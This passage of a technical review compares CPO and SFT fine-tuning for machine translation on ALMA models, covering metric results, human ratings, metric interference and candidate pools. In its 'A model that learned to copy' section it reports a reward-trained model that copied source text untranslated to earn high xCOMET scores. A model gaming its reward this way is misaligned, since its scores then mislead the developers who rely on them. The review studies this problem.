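| xCOMET | Into English | 87.80 | 89.13 | 89.95 |
| xCOMET | Out of English | 91.91 | 92.38 | 92.75 |
| CometKiwi | Into English | 80.86 | 81.70 | 82.04 |
| CometKiwi | Out of English | 81.17 | 81.93 | 83.64 |

CPO leads in every row, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report that its advantage on the alignment metric is statistically significant under a one-tailed paired t-test at the 5% level. The test compares the two models' scores sentence by sentence to check whether one model's are reliably higher. With thousands of sentences in each direction, it can detect very small differences. It does not measure how much the scores would change if someone trained the same model again with a different random seed.

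With pairs picked by xCOMET, CPO scored higher than SFT on xCOMET in nine of the ten translation directions. The exception was English to Czech, where CPO scored 90.86 and SFT scored 91.49. Xu and colleagues had found CPO ahead for Czech by 1.6 points on the same metric, so results for a single language are not very stable.

CPO also outscored SFT on the 2023 WMT test data, by a larger margin out of English than into it. The base model, SFT and CPO scored 88.00, 88.96 and 89.77 on xCOMET into English, and 86.19, 87.07 and 88.09 out of English.

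#### Does the gain carry over to a related metric?

A gain from CPO is less interesting if it appears only on the metric used to choose the preference pairs. Xu and colleagues tested this by rebuilding their pairs with CometKiwi alone and then with xCOMET alone. For translation out of English, the CPO models trained on these pairs scored 85.87 and 85.43 respectively on CometKiwi, against 82.66 for the base model. Most of the CometKiwi gain therefore remained when the pairs were chosen with xCOMET instead.

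The second study found a weaker link. With pairs picked by CometKiwi, CPO scored 92.19 on xCOMET when translating out of English, below the 92.44 that SFT scored with the same pairs. With pairs picked by xCOMET, the gain did carry over to CometKiwi, where CPO scored 83.60 and SFT scored 81.67.

Agreement between these two metrics is limited evidence. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that neural metrics are correlated because they have similar training data. If so, they could share the same mistakes.

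### Does SFT help or hurt out of English?

For translation out of English, SFT lowered both neural scores in the first study but raised both in the second, although the studies used the same base model and nearly the same training data. Several differences between the experiments might explain this.

One possible explanation is that the teams generated their test translations differently. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. Their base model scored lower than the same model did in the first study when translating from English into each of the five languages. For Czech, its CometKiwi score was 81.96, against 84.24 in the first study. If the first study used a more thorough search for probable translations, that would explain the gap. It would also leave SFT less to fix, because the search would already avoid some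 of the mistakes of greedy decoding.

The extra pairs judged by people could also matter. Xu and colleagues added these for English to German and English to Chinese, while the second study used only the pairs built from FLORES-200. In the first study, SFT raised both scores for German and Chinese and lowered both for Czech, Icelandic and Russian. The extra data may have biased the model towards the two languages it covered. But fewer than 2,000 of the roughly 20,000 pairs were of this kind, and the pattern could be a coincidence.

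The choice of metric is a less likely cause, because SFT improved on the base model in the second study whether the pairs were chosen with xCOMET or CometKiwi.

Neither team ran an experiment to separate these explanations. Both changes are small, so the disagreement matters less than it might seem. Still, it means one can't safely generalise from the original paper that SFT makes out-of-English translation worse.

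### Would people notice the difference?

The thresholds from Kocmi and colleagues help relate these gaps to human judgements. A gap of 1.24 points on xCOMET and CometKiwi corresponds to 80% agreement, and they also list gaps for agreement levels from 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

This table applies those estimates to CPO's lead over SFT. For the second study, it uses the metric that picked the pairs.

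| Study | Direction | Metric | CPO's lead over SFT | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Into English | CometKiwi | 0.44 | 60–65% |
| Xu and colleagues | Into English | xCOMET | 0.71 | 65–70% |
| Xu and colleagues | Out of English | CometKiwi | 3.32 | 90–95% |
| Xu and colleagues | Out of English | xCOMET | 1.51 | 80–85% |
| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | Into English | xCOMET | 0.82 | 70–75% |
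| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | Out of English | xCOMET | 0.37 | about 60% |
| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | Into English | CometKiwi | 0.34 | 55–60% |
| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | Out of English | CometKiwi | 1.71 | 85–90% |

Only three of the eight gaps pass the 80% mark, all for translation out of English. For translation into English, a statistical test can detect what the rejected option adds, but people comparing the two systems might well miss it.

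Even these percentages are probably too favourable to CPO. They describe how a metric's scores usually relate to human judgement, and that relationship can weaken when developers train a model on preferences derived from the metric. The model can learn the metric's quirks and gain a point without the improvement in quality that a point normally indicates. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues repeat Kocmi and colleagues' warning about evaluating a system with the metric that guided its training.

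Xu and colleagues argued that such bias was unlikely in their case because SFT and DPO, trained on the same metric-selected data, still scored lower on that metric when translating out of English. They inferred that it must be hard to raise the score without really improving the translations. This argument is weak because SFT and DPO might just be worse at optimising whatever the metric rewards, including its mistakes. A method that raises the score more effectively has more opportunity to exploit those mistakes, so its higher score can't rule out that it did.

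### The human evaluation

Direct evidence has to come from people reading the translations, and Xu and colleagues ran such a test. They took 400 Chinese sentences from the test set and showed four bilingual speakers two English translations of each, one from the base model and one from ALMA-R, the model trained with CPO. The translations appeared in random order, and the raters did not know which model had produced which. The raters scored each translation from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), where 4 meant that it kept most of the meaning and had only minor problems.

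The base model averaged 4.86 and ALMA-R averaged 5.16. The paper's "win ratios" of 62.5% for the base model and 77.8% for ALMA-R count every tie as a win for both models. ALMA-R actually won on 37.5% of sentences and the base model on 22.2%, or roughly 150 sentences to 89, and the other 40.3% tied. If the two models were equally good, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

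CPO training improved these readers' ratings of Chinese-to-English translations by about a third of a point on a seven-step scale. But each rater scored a different 100 sentences, so there is no way to check whether the raters agreed.

The larger problem for this question is that the test left out SFT. On CometKiwi, the base model scored 74.41 for Chinese to English, SFT scored 76.03 and CPO scored 77.17. SFT therefore achieved more than half of CPO's gain over the base model on that metric, and a little under half on xCOMET. If human scores followed the same pattern, SFT would have scored about midway between 4.86 and 5.16, and 400 sentences might not have been enough to distinguish it from CPO.

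CPO's biggest lead over SFT, 3.32 points, is in translation out of English, but the raters saw only translations into English. The strongest evidence in either study that the rejected option helps is therefore not supported by human evaluation.

### What later translation studies add

ALMA-R is now an old model. In the Tower+ report of June 2025, Rei and colleagues give it an xCOMET score of 80.97 averaged over seven widely used languages, compared with 81.93 for Gemma 2 9B, a smaller general-purpose model, and 86.25 for Tower+ 9B. A much stronger base model might make fewer of the small errors that CPO was meant to remove, or it might need the contrast more because it has less left to learn from imitation. The later studies offer only indirect evidence on this, since none of them repeats the comparison of SFT and CPO on the same pairs.

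#### Tower+

Rei and colleagues tried two losses for preference training after SFT. DPO improved translation little or not at all over the SFT model, as Xu and colleagues had found with ALMA. Rei and colleagues kept Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), a variant of DPO that gives more weight to pairs the current model is likely to produce, because it worked better.

Professional linguists produced some of their translation pairs by correcting the output of an earlier Tower model or comparing different translations. For the rest, they sampled 24 translations of each text and took the best and worst according to COMET-22. They then checked the order of each pair with MetricX and a language model judge, to reduce bias from any one metric.

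In a stage-by-stage test on Gemma 2 9B, WPO reportedly brought substantial improvements in translation and general chat ability. But the WPO stage introduced new data as well as a new loss. Without a comparison model that continued SFT on the chosen outputs from those pairs, it's impossible to tell how much the rejected outputs contributed.

#### Terminology learned from post-edits

A post-edit is a machine translation that a person has corrected. It supplies a preference pair with no extra annotation, since the corrected version can serve as the chosen output and the original as the rejected one. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, trained on these pairs and got their best results by doing SFT on the post-edits first. As with DPO on ALMA, contrastive training worked best when combined with imitation.

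A follow-up by some of the same researchers comes closer to isolating the effect of the rejected option. In *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits*, Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025) worked on company documents in which one English term can have many German translations. Their dictionary lists 27 for "transfer", including one for moving data and another for handing over goods. They collected 123,518 examples in which the machine translation used a valid term from the dictionary and an editor replaced it with a different one.

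The experiment began with a 7-billion-parameter Tower model that chose the editor's term 36.1% of the time. SFT on the post-edits raised this to 53.7%. Training then continued from the SFT model with several combinations of losses. The "term-only" versions compute the loss only on the term's tokens.

| Further training | Uses rejected output? | Term accuracy | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT baseline) | no | 53.7% | 83.14 |
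| Term-only SFT | no | 56.1% | 82.74 |
| SFT + term-only SFT | no | 55.8% | 83.01 |
| SFT + preference loss | yes | 54.6% | 82.65 |
| Term-only SFT + term-only preference loss | yes | 55.9% | 82.62 |
| SFT + term-only preference loss | yes | 55.6% | 83.15 |
| All four losses | yes | 56.3% | 83.03 |

The combination of all four losses scored highest, but only 0.2 points above term-only SFT, which uses no rejected outputs. It scored half a point above the two kinds of SFT together, but those two runs also weighted the SFT losses differently. About 1,000 of the 2,000 test sentences involved a corrected term, so half a point is roughly five terms.

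Berger and colleagues found a significant improvement over the baseline only in the last two rows of the table, which both use the rejected output. They suggest that the other results varied more, which would explain why the improvement was significant at 55.6% but not at 56.1%. Term-only SFT also scored significantly lower on COMET, while the last two combinations did not. The rejected option may therefore have made the improvement more reliable, but most of the gain in accuracy came from imitation and from focusing on the right words.

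Like CPO, the loss in this study has no reference model and includes an SFT term, but it aims for a fixed margin between the two outputs, while CPO keeps rewarding a wider one. Berger and colleagues noticed during development that the preference loss could easily outweigh the SFT term when the model already fitted the post-edits well, because the SFT gradient was then small. The same could happen in CPO.

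#### When the chosen output is worse than the model

*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, September 2026) tests a case in which imitation should do badly. The researchers had a large archive of human corrections to the output of Amazon's older translation systems. Their current model, the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, often produced better translations than the corrected ones, although the editors' versions were still better in style and fluency.

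They trained GPT-OSS on 24,000 English-to-Hindi pairs from this archive. A language model judged 5,000 test segments on seven aspects of quality, and they counted the share that passed all seven. SFT on the corrections raised that share by 1.8 percentage points, while DPO lowered it by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. Their own loss, StalePO, raised it by 14.9 points, and professional translators who checked 2,000 of the segments measured a gain of 13.8 points.

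StalePO learns from the difference between the two outputs without treating the chosen one as a target. It tends to lower the probability of both, especially the rejected one, while a separate term protects the translation the model would have written by itself. The result shows that a pair can contain useful information even when its chosen output is not worth copying. But StalePO also uses the model's own translation, which SFT does not, so the 13-point difference between them is not due to the rejected output alone.

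Dhaipule and colleagues did not run CPO. They call SFT its "degenerate case" and argue that CPO would be harmful here because it also raises the probability of the chosen output. That is a reasonable worry about the likelihood term, but SFT is a poor stand-in for CPO because the two differed by more than three points on the same pairs in the original ALMA experiment.

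## Which other measures fall, and does quality fall with them?

CPO's main side effect is lower scores on BLEU and chrF, the two metrics that measure overlap with a human reference. The drop occurs mostly in translation out of English, where SFT on the same pairs lowers these scores little or not at all. Scores on neural metrics not used to choose the pairs rise at the same time, so the evidence conflicts on whether the translations got better or worse.

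### Translation out of English

The table combines results from the original study (Xu and colleagues) and the second study (Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues). The second study's results come from the runs that used xCOMET to pick the pairs. Lower MetricX scores are better.

| Study and test data | Metric | Base | SFT | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, WMT 2021–22 | BLEU | 31.87 | 30.90 | 27.03 |
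| Original, WMT 2021–22 | COMET-22 | 87.00 | 87.07 | 87.74 |
| Second, WMT 2022 | chrF | 49.49 | 50.28 | 47.69 |
| Second, WMT 2022 | BLEU | 28.28 | 28.91 | 25.63 |
| Second, WMT 2022 | MetricX | 1.83 | 1.77 | 1.64 |
| Second, WMT 2023 | chrF | 47.31 | 48.38 | 44.29 |
| Second, WMT 2023 | BLEU | 29.43 | 30.39 | 25.15 |
| Second, WMT 2023 | MetricX | 2.42 | 2.30 | 2.09 |

In the original study, CPO lowered BLEU for all five target languages, from a drop of 3.75 points for German to 6.06 for Czech. BLEU for the 7-billion-parameter model also fell, from 29.78 before training to 29.45 after SFT and 25.41 after CPO. DPO left the larger model at 30.87, almost level with SFT. A contrastive loss therefore doesn't always reduce overlap this much, although DPO also did not improve the translations on any neural average.

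SFT lowered BLEU by about a point in the original study but raised BLEU and chrF on both test sets in the second. The claim that SFT does not lower other scores is therefore true of the second study and only roughly true of the first.

Using CometKiwi to pick the pairs made little difference. On the 2022 data, CPO then scored 48.11 on chrF and SFT scored 50.49.

In the original study, CPO finished 3.87 BLEU points below SFT. The thresholds from Kocmi and colleagues imply that a gap of 3.35 is enough for human judges to agree with BLEU's ranking 85% of the time. But CPO led by 3.32 points on CometKiwi, which implies that judges would prefer CPO 90–95% of the time. At least one of these estimates must be badly wrong for models trained this way.

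### Translation into English

Into English, the lexical averages hardly move, and CPO ends close to SFT.

| Study and test data | Metric | Base | SFT | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, WMT 2021–22 | BLEU | 35.82 | 36.53 | 35.45 |
| Original, WMT 2021–22 | COMET-22 | 84.59 | 85.01 | 85.21 |
| Second, WMT 2022 | chrF | 58.53 | 59.82 | 59.83 |
| Second, WMT 2022 | BLEU | 31.78 | 32.92 | 32.41 |
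| Second, WMT 2022 | MetricX | 2.42 | 2.37 | 2.27 |
| Second, WMT 2023 | chrF | 52.30 | 53.30 | 53.47 |
| Second, WMT 2023 | BLEU | 25.37 | 26.38 | 26.32 |
| Second, WMT 2023 | MetricX | 3.23 | 3.17 | 3.02 |

The BLEU average in the original study includes Icelandic, where the score rose by nearly three points, and four other languages, where it fell. The largest fall was for Chinese, from 25.46 to 23.23, compared with 24.54 for SFT.

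### Pairs chosen by chrF

If CPO made translations worse in general, lexical scores would fall whichever metric picked the pairs. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also ran the experiment with chrF as the alignment metric. To do this properly, they had to remove the human references from the candidate pool, because a reference compared with itself always gets a perfect chrF score and so is always the chosen output. With the references left in, CPO lowered even chrF.

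Without them, the pool for each sentence held one translation from GPT-4 and one from the base model, and the one closer to the reference by chrF was chosen. These results are for translation out of English on the 2022 data.

| Metric | Base | SFT | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 49.49 | 50.57 | 51.11 |
| BLEU | 28.28 | 29.06 | 28.32 |
| CometKiwi | 81.17 | 80.96 | 79.37 |
| xCOMET | 91.91 | 91.99 | 90.83 |
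| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.83 | 1.86 | 2.00 |

The trade-off is now reversed, as CPO raised chrF more than SFT did but worsened all three neural metrics, which SFT barely changed. The same happened on the 2023 data, where CPO raised chrF from 47.31 to 49.59 but lowered CometKiwi from 73.08 to 71.82. For translation into English, there was again almost no conflict between the metrics, since CPO raised both chrF (to 60.63) and CometKiwi (to 81.52).

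CPO scored lower than SFT on BLEU on both test sets while scoring higher on chrF, even though the two metrics measure much the same thing. So some of CPO's gain on chrF did not carry over even to the metric most like it.

### Are the references at fault?

Xu and colleagues discuss their BLEU results under the heading "Stop Using BLEU". They argue that BLEU is useful for checking whether a weak system basically works, but loses its value once systems can produce many different good translations. They recommend reference-free metrics because references may be poor, though they don't altogether reject metrics that use them.

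In the Martelly example, a translation that spells out the name of Haiti's electoral council overlaps less with "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years" than one that keeps the abbreviation. A model that learned to include such details would score lower on BLEU without translating any worse.

Reference-based neural metrics lend this some support. CPO scored higher than SFT on both COMET-22 and MetricX, which used the same reference translations as BLEU. Xu and colleagues also reported BLEURT, a reference-based neural metric from outside the COMET family. CPO raised BLEURT from 75.02 to 76.04 for translation out of English and from 73.96 to 74.79 for translation into English, with gains for every language. They gave no BLEURT score for SFT, so these gains don't show that the rejected output helped.

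Poor references don't explain why BLEU falls more in one direction than the other, though. In the original study's test data, the references scored higher on CometKiwi than the base model's translations out of English (83.47 to 82.66) but lower than its translations into English (80.10 to 81.50). If poor references caused the loss of BLEU, the loss should be largest into English, but it is largest out of English.

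Other strong systems also kept their overlap with the reference translations. GPT-4 scored 33.23 BLEU out of English, more than six points above the CPO model. The WMT competition winners scored 38.98, and their CometKiwi average of 84.81 was within a point of CPO's 85.74. Xu and colleagues suspect that some winners may have trained on text close to the test set, but the results still show that a system can score well on both kinds of metric.

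The comparison with SFT is the most informative. SFT imitated the same chosen outputs, and in the second study its chrF rose. If CPO's chrF fell only because better translations overlap less with the references, imitating those translations should have lowered chrF for SFT too. CPO changed the model's wording in a way that imitation did not, and the experiments on the candidate pool and the objective give some evidence about why.

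The fall in lexical scores may still be harmless, because CPO may have moved the model towards correct phrasings that differ from the reference. We can't tell from these scores whether it did.

### Metric interference

The neural scores have a problem of their own, because a neural metric chose the training pairs. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this metric interference: developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. An ordinary evaluation computes

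$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}(x,\, h(x),\, r)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the metric, $x$ the source sentence, $h(x)$ the system's translation and $r$ the reference. Under interference this becomes

$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}(x,\, h(x;\, \mathcal{M}'),\, r)$$

where $\mathcal{M}'$ is the metric that influenced the system. It may be $\mathcal{M}$ itself or one with similar biases.

Choosing translations by a metric can inflate their scores on that metric. Suppose two translations both deserve a score of 90, but the metric gives one 92 and the other 88. Choosing the higher-scoring one produces an apparent gain of two points, all of it due to the metric's error. If a second metric shares half of that error, it gives the chosen translation 91 and seems to confirm half of the gain. Checking with a second metric helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first's.

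Pombal and colleagues class preference optimisation as a form of indirect interference, because the metric affects the output through the model's parameters. They did not test preference optimisation itself, but their experiments cover two other cases whose effects happen to resemble those of SFT and CPO.

#### Choosing training data with a metric

In the milder case, they used metrics to select data for ordinary fine-tuning. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. One version used a random sample, and three others each used the pairs that scored highest on one metric (CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX). On English-to-Chinese test data, each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it had selected, so it is hard to say which selection was best.

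However, lexical and neural scores mostly rose together, as in the second ALMA study. Selecting examples with CometKiwi instead of at random raised chrF from 24.36 to 26.57 and BLEU from 21.70 to 26.16. Like SFT on chosen outputs, this method trains the model to imitate examples that a metric picked.

#### Choosing translations with a metric

The stronger case was minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The system generates several translations of each sentence, uses a metric to score each one against the others, and outputs the one with the best average score. Pombal and colleagues generated 20 candidates per sentence with Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, and compared the results with greedy decoding. These are the English-to-Chinese scores.

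| Decoding | chrF | BLEU | COMET-22 | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |

MBR with COMET-22 lowered BLEU by 4.25 points and raised COMET-22 by 1.16. CPO lowered ALMA's BLEU by 5.78 points and raised its COMET-22 by 0.90. The two methods work very differently, but the trade-off looks similar, and in MBR's case a metric's influence certainly caused it. Tests with a larger Tower model and a pool of 50 candidates led to similar conclusions.

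MetricX and CometKiwi scores also improved when translations were selected using COMET-22 or BLEURT. This weakens the supporting evidence for CPO, since COMET-22, BLEURT and MetricX scores would probably have risen somewhat even if part of the gain was spurious. Using a language model as the judge was no safer. When Pombal and colleagues selected Chinese-to-English translations with the judge model Prometheus 2, its own scores rose but COMET-22 fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

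Pombal and colleagues also measured how often COMET-22 and chrF agreed on the direction of change for individual sentences. As a baseline, they compared the 7-billion-parameter Tower model with the 70-billion one, a difference that no metric had influenced, and the two metrics agreed on more than 70% of sentences. When they compared greedy decoding with COMET-22 decoding, agreement fell to about 63%. Sentences with no change in chrF still gained almost two points of COMET-22 on average, a gap that would normally mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system 95% of the time.

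They then checked COMET-22 against human ratings from the 2024 WMT competition and found a similar distortion. A Tower model that used COMET-22 for MBR decoding ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in the human evaluation.

#### A correction and its limits

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It learns to predict each translated sentence's COMET-22 score from its scores on other metrics, using output from a system that no metric influenced. It then applies the same prediction to the affected system, which lowers a translation's COMET-22 score if it is much higher than its other scores would normally imply.

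They tested MintAdjust on pairs of WMT 2024 systems that each included the affected Tower system. The figures below give soft pairwise accuracy, which is closer to 1 the more closely a metric matches human raters in how it ranks two systems and in the statistical confidence of that ranking.

| Metric | All pairs | Pairs with a strong rival |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
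| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET-22, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| COMET-22 with MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The correction makes almost no difference across all pairs and only a small difference against strong competing models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Even without the correction, COMET-22 did at least as well as the other neural metrics, so replacing the compromised metric with one of them would not have helped.

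The chrF row matters most for CPO. Even though the system's neural scores were inflated, chrF agreed with human raters far less often than the inflated metric did, and when the system was compared with strong rivals, chrF did no better than chance. Pombal and colleagues note that lexical metrics may be biased against a system that a neural metric has influenced, and that nobody has yet separated this bias from real differences in quality. A fall in chrF or BLEU is therefore a sign that the wording has changed, but a poor measure of how much quality has changed.

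References were still useful when metrics were combined. MintAdjust reached 0.866 when it used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other competing systems, compared with 0.820 when it used only reference-free metrics. This is evidence against Xu and colleagues' advice to rely on reference-free metrics, although it comes from one affected system.

Interference could also explain a disagreement between metrics that Xu and colleagues attribute to the reference translations. For translation into English, their CPO model scored higher than the WMT winners on xCOMET (89.11 to 87.13) but lower on COMET-22 (85.21 to 85.60). COMET-22 uses references, but Xu and colleagues had also used xCOMET to help choose the CPO model's training pairs, so either fact could account for the difference.

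The run with pairs chosen by chrF is easier to interpret. No neural metric influenced that selection, so the drop in all three neural scores is fairly good evidence that the translations got worse. When pairs are chosen by a neural metric, only the lexical metrics are independent of the selection, and they are less reliable measures of quality.

### A model that learned to copy

Interference can also produce output that is plainly wrong. In *TAPO*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2026) used a reinforcement learning method built on GRPO to teach two 3-billion-parameter models to solve maths problems written in languages other than English. The models had to translate each problem into English before solving it, and part of their reward depended on the translation's score on xCOMET, CometKiwi or ChrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words.

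With xCOMET as the reward, the Qwen model learned to copy the original problem without translating it, because this often earned a high score. Huang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which supplied none of the rewards, to rate the translations from 0 to 100.

| Reward metric | German | Spanish | French | Swahili | Average of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 84.07 | 87.30 | 85.89 | 7.72 | 67.42 |
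| xCOMET | 51.49 | 51.52 | 54.85 | 0.00 | 61.04 |
| CometKiwi | 85.82 | 89.02 | 87.21 | 30.03 | 73.87 |
| ChrF++ | 87.47 | 89.83 | 87.11 | 29.29 | 74.64 |

The four languages in which translation collapsed are the only ones of the ten that use the Latin alphabet. The xCOMET-trained model did better than the base model in Japanese, Thai, Bengali and Telugu, so the exploit did not work in every language. The Llama model, trained with the same reward, did not learn the exploit, and its average rating rose from 66.00 to 77.76.

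Accuracy on the maths problems gave little warning. The Qwen model trained with xCOMET solved 76.2% of them, against 76.4% for a version trained without any translation reward. ChrF++ was the safer reward in this case because untranslated German shares few words with an English reference. A lexical metric can thus catch a gross failure that a neural one misses, even though it can't rank good translations reliably.

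CPO should be less prone to this failure. In reinforcement learning, the model can find an exploit by chance and then be rewarded for it repeatedly. CPO's pairs are fixed in advance, and few of their chosen outputs would have left a whole sentence untranslated. But CPO shares a subtler weakness with the *TAPO* experiment. If xCOMET overrates some feature of a translation, chosen outputs will contain that feature more often than rejected ones, and the preference term will push the model further toward it.

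### What human readers could settle

For Chinese-to-English translation, CPO lowered BLEU without lowering quality, judging by the human test of ALMA-R. BLEU fell by 2.23 points, but raters preferred CPO's translations to the base model's. BLEURT also rose by 2.11 points, its largest gain for any language.

That result may not extend to translation out of English. Even the smallest BLEU loss there was 3.75 points, for German, and Xu and colleagues did not have people rate those translations. In the second study, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used only automatic metrics and list human evaluation as future work.

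A useful study would have raters score translations out of English from the base model, the SFT model and the CPO model, with the last two trained on the same pairs. The raters would need to be fluent in the target language and unaware of which model produced each translation. At least two of them should score each sentence, to show how far they agree.

The number of sentences matters because SFT and CPO may be close. In the ALMA-R test, about 40% of comparisons were ties. If that rate held and CPO won 60% of the rest, about 320 sentences would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. If it won only 55%, the study would need about 1,300 sentences for each language.

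Raters should mark specific errors, such as omissions, additions, wrong meanings and unnatural phrasing, because an overall preference would not explain the fall in BLEU and chrF. The researchers could then examine the sentences where CPO's chrF fell furthest below SFT's. If those sentences contain no more errors than the rest, CPO has mostly changed the wording. If they contain more additions or omissions, the lower lexical scores reflect a real loss of quality that the neural metrics did not capture.

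The same ratings would show how inflated the neural scores are. Researchers could compare each model's gain on CometKiwi with its gain in human ratings. If a CometKiwi point from CPO corresponds to a smaller human gain than a point from SFT, part of CPO's lead on that metric is spurious. They could also fit MintAdjust to the base model's translations and test whether it brings the two models' scores closer to the ratings. The study should be kept separate from the choice of training pairs, because ratings used to tune a model would also be subject to interference.

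## Do the side effects come from the objective or from the candidate pool?

The side effects seem to come from the combination of the objective and the candidate pool. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained SFT and CPO models on pairs from several candidate pools, and CPO fell well behind SFT on chrF only when the pool contained human references. But SFT on those same pairs raised chrF, so the references were not harmful on their own.

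### Two objectives, three pools

The results below are for translation out of English, where the lexical scores fell. The full pool has the three sources that Xu and colleagues used: the human reference, GPT-4 and the base model. The pool without references keeps the other two. The single-system pool contains only translations sampled from the base model, and the team picked pairs from it that matched the full pool's pairs in quality.

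| Candidate pool | CPO minus SFT, chrF, WMT 2022 | CPO minus SFT, chrF, WMT 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| References, GPT-4 and base model | −2.59 | −4.09 |
| GPT-4 and base model | +0.62 | +0.23 |
| Base model only, quality-matched | −0.39 | −0.78 |

The fall in chrF depends on both the objective and the candidate pool. With references in the pool, SFT finished 0.79 points above the base model on the 2022 data, while CPO finished 1.80 points below it. If the pool alone caused the fall, SFT would have lost chrF too, and the gap between the two methods would have stayed near zero. Removing the references changed that gap by 3.21 points on the 2022 data and 4.32 on the 2023 data, whereas CPO would have trailed SFT by a similar amount in every row if the objective alone were responsible. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another.

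The table also suggests that the problem is the human references in particular. The pool without references still contains GPT-4's translations, and CPO did slightly better than SFT there. This explanation is narrower than the contrast Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues draw in their abstract between candidates from the base model and candidates from "multiple external systems", which could suggest that any outside text causes trouble.

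The gaps in the lower two rows are all under a point, and retraining the same models with different random seeds might change them by that much. They are too small to show that GPT-4's translations keep chrF from falling, or that a small side effect remains with the single-system pool. The change from the top row to either of the others is much larger and appears on both test sets.

### What does removing the references cost?

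Removing the references also removes most of CPO's gains on the neural metrics. These are the CometKiwi gains over the base model, again for translation out of English.

| Training | CometKiwi gain |
|---|---|
| CPO, references in the pool | 2.43 |
| CPO, references removed | 0.80 |
| CPO, single-system pool | 1.74 |
| SFT, references in the pool | 0.50 |

Without references, CPO keeps only a third of its gain and finishes 0.30 CometKiwi points above SFT trained on the full pool. A developer who already had SFT working would have little reason to switch. The single-system pool is a better tradeoff, since it keeps 72% of the gain and closes most of the chrF gap. It loses about 0.3 CometKiwi points for each chrF point by which it narrows the gap, compared with about 0.5 when the references are removed.

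Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues conclude that a pool drawn only from the base model performs comparably to one built from several systems and keeps the metrics more consistent. These numbers clearly support the claim about consistency, but "comparably" slightly overstates the CometKiwi result in this direction, where the base-model pool scores 0.69 points lower.

It is hard to know how much of the lost gain was real. A neural metric picked the pairs, so some of the 2.43 points may be the kind of inflation Pombal and colleagues describe, in which case the remedy does less harm than it appears to. But the FLORES-200 references for translation out of English score higher on average than either model's translations. Dropping them removes some of the best targets from the pool, so at least part of the loss is probably real.

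### When the reference is always the chosen output

CPO may train the model to avoid the wording of human translators. In a mixed pool, the reference sometimes has the lowest score and becomes the rejected output. CPO would then push the model away from it, which would reduce the model's overlap with the test references. SFT would not have this effect because it doesn't train on the rejected output.

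Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also ran versions of the experiment in which the chosen output always came from one source, either the human reference, GPT-4 or the base model. The run with references is the best test of the guess that CPO lost chrF by learning to avoid references, because a reference is never rejected and every pair trains the model towards human wording. If the guess is right, the loss should disappear in that run.

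SFT scored 50.12 chrF, slightly above the base model's 49.49, but CPO dropped to 39.81. CPO also fell below the base model on every other metric the team reported. Training the model towards references with a contrastive loss therefore reduced its overlap with them. The gap between CPO and SFT was about four times as large as it was after training on the ordinary mixed pairs.

The results by translation direction also count against the guess. References lose to machine translations more often when the translation is into English than when it is out of English. A model that learned to avoid rejected references should therefore lose more overlap with the references when translating into English, but CPO and SFT ended up with almost the same chrF in that direction.

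Lexical and neural scores both dropped in this run, so the translations almost certainly got worse. It isn't clear that the usual fall in chrF reflects worse translations.

How often references were chosen might explain the size of the ordinary fall. In the dataset that Xu and colleagues built, references made up between 17% and 27% of the chosen outputs, depending on the language. If they made up about a quarter in the second study too, the 2.59-point gap there would be roughly in proportion to the 10.31-point gap when references were always chosen. But two data points are too few to show a trend, the percentages cover both directions of translation, and the second study picked its pairs with a different metric. An easy check would be to run CPO with references as the chosen output in 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% of pairs.

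In the run with references, every rejected output is now a machine translation, often one that the base model would be likely to write itself. A plausible explanation is that CPO taught the model to stop writing what it normally writes without teaching it to write like a human translator. It had only about 2,000 sentences per direction to learn from, and a new sentence has no reference to copy. Probability would then have moved to translations that resemble neither output in the pair, which the preference term does not prevent.

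### What happens when a machine system leaves the pool?

Xu and colleagues removed the machine systems from the pool one at a time and retrained with CPO. The neural scores fell notably for translation out of English when they removed ALMA's translations, and significantly for translation into English when they removed GPT-4's.

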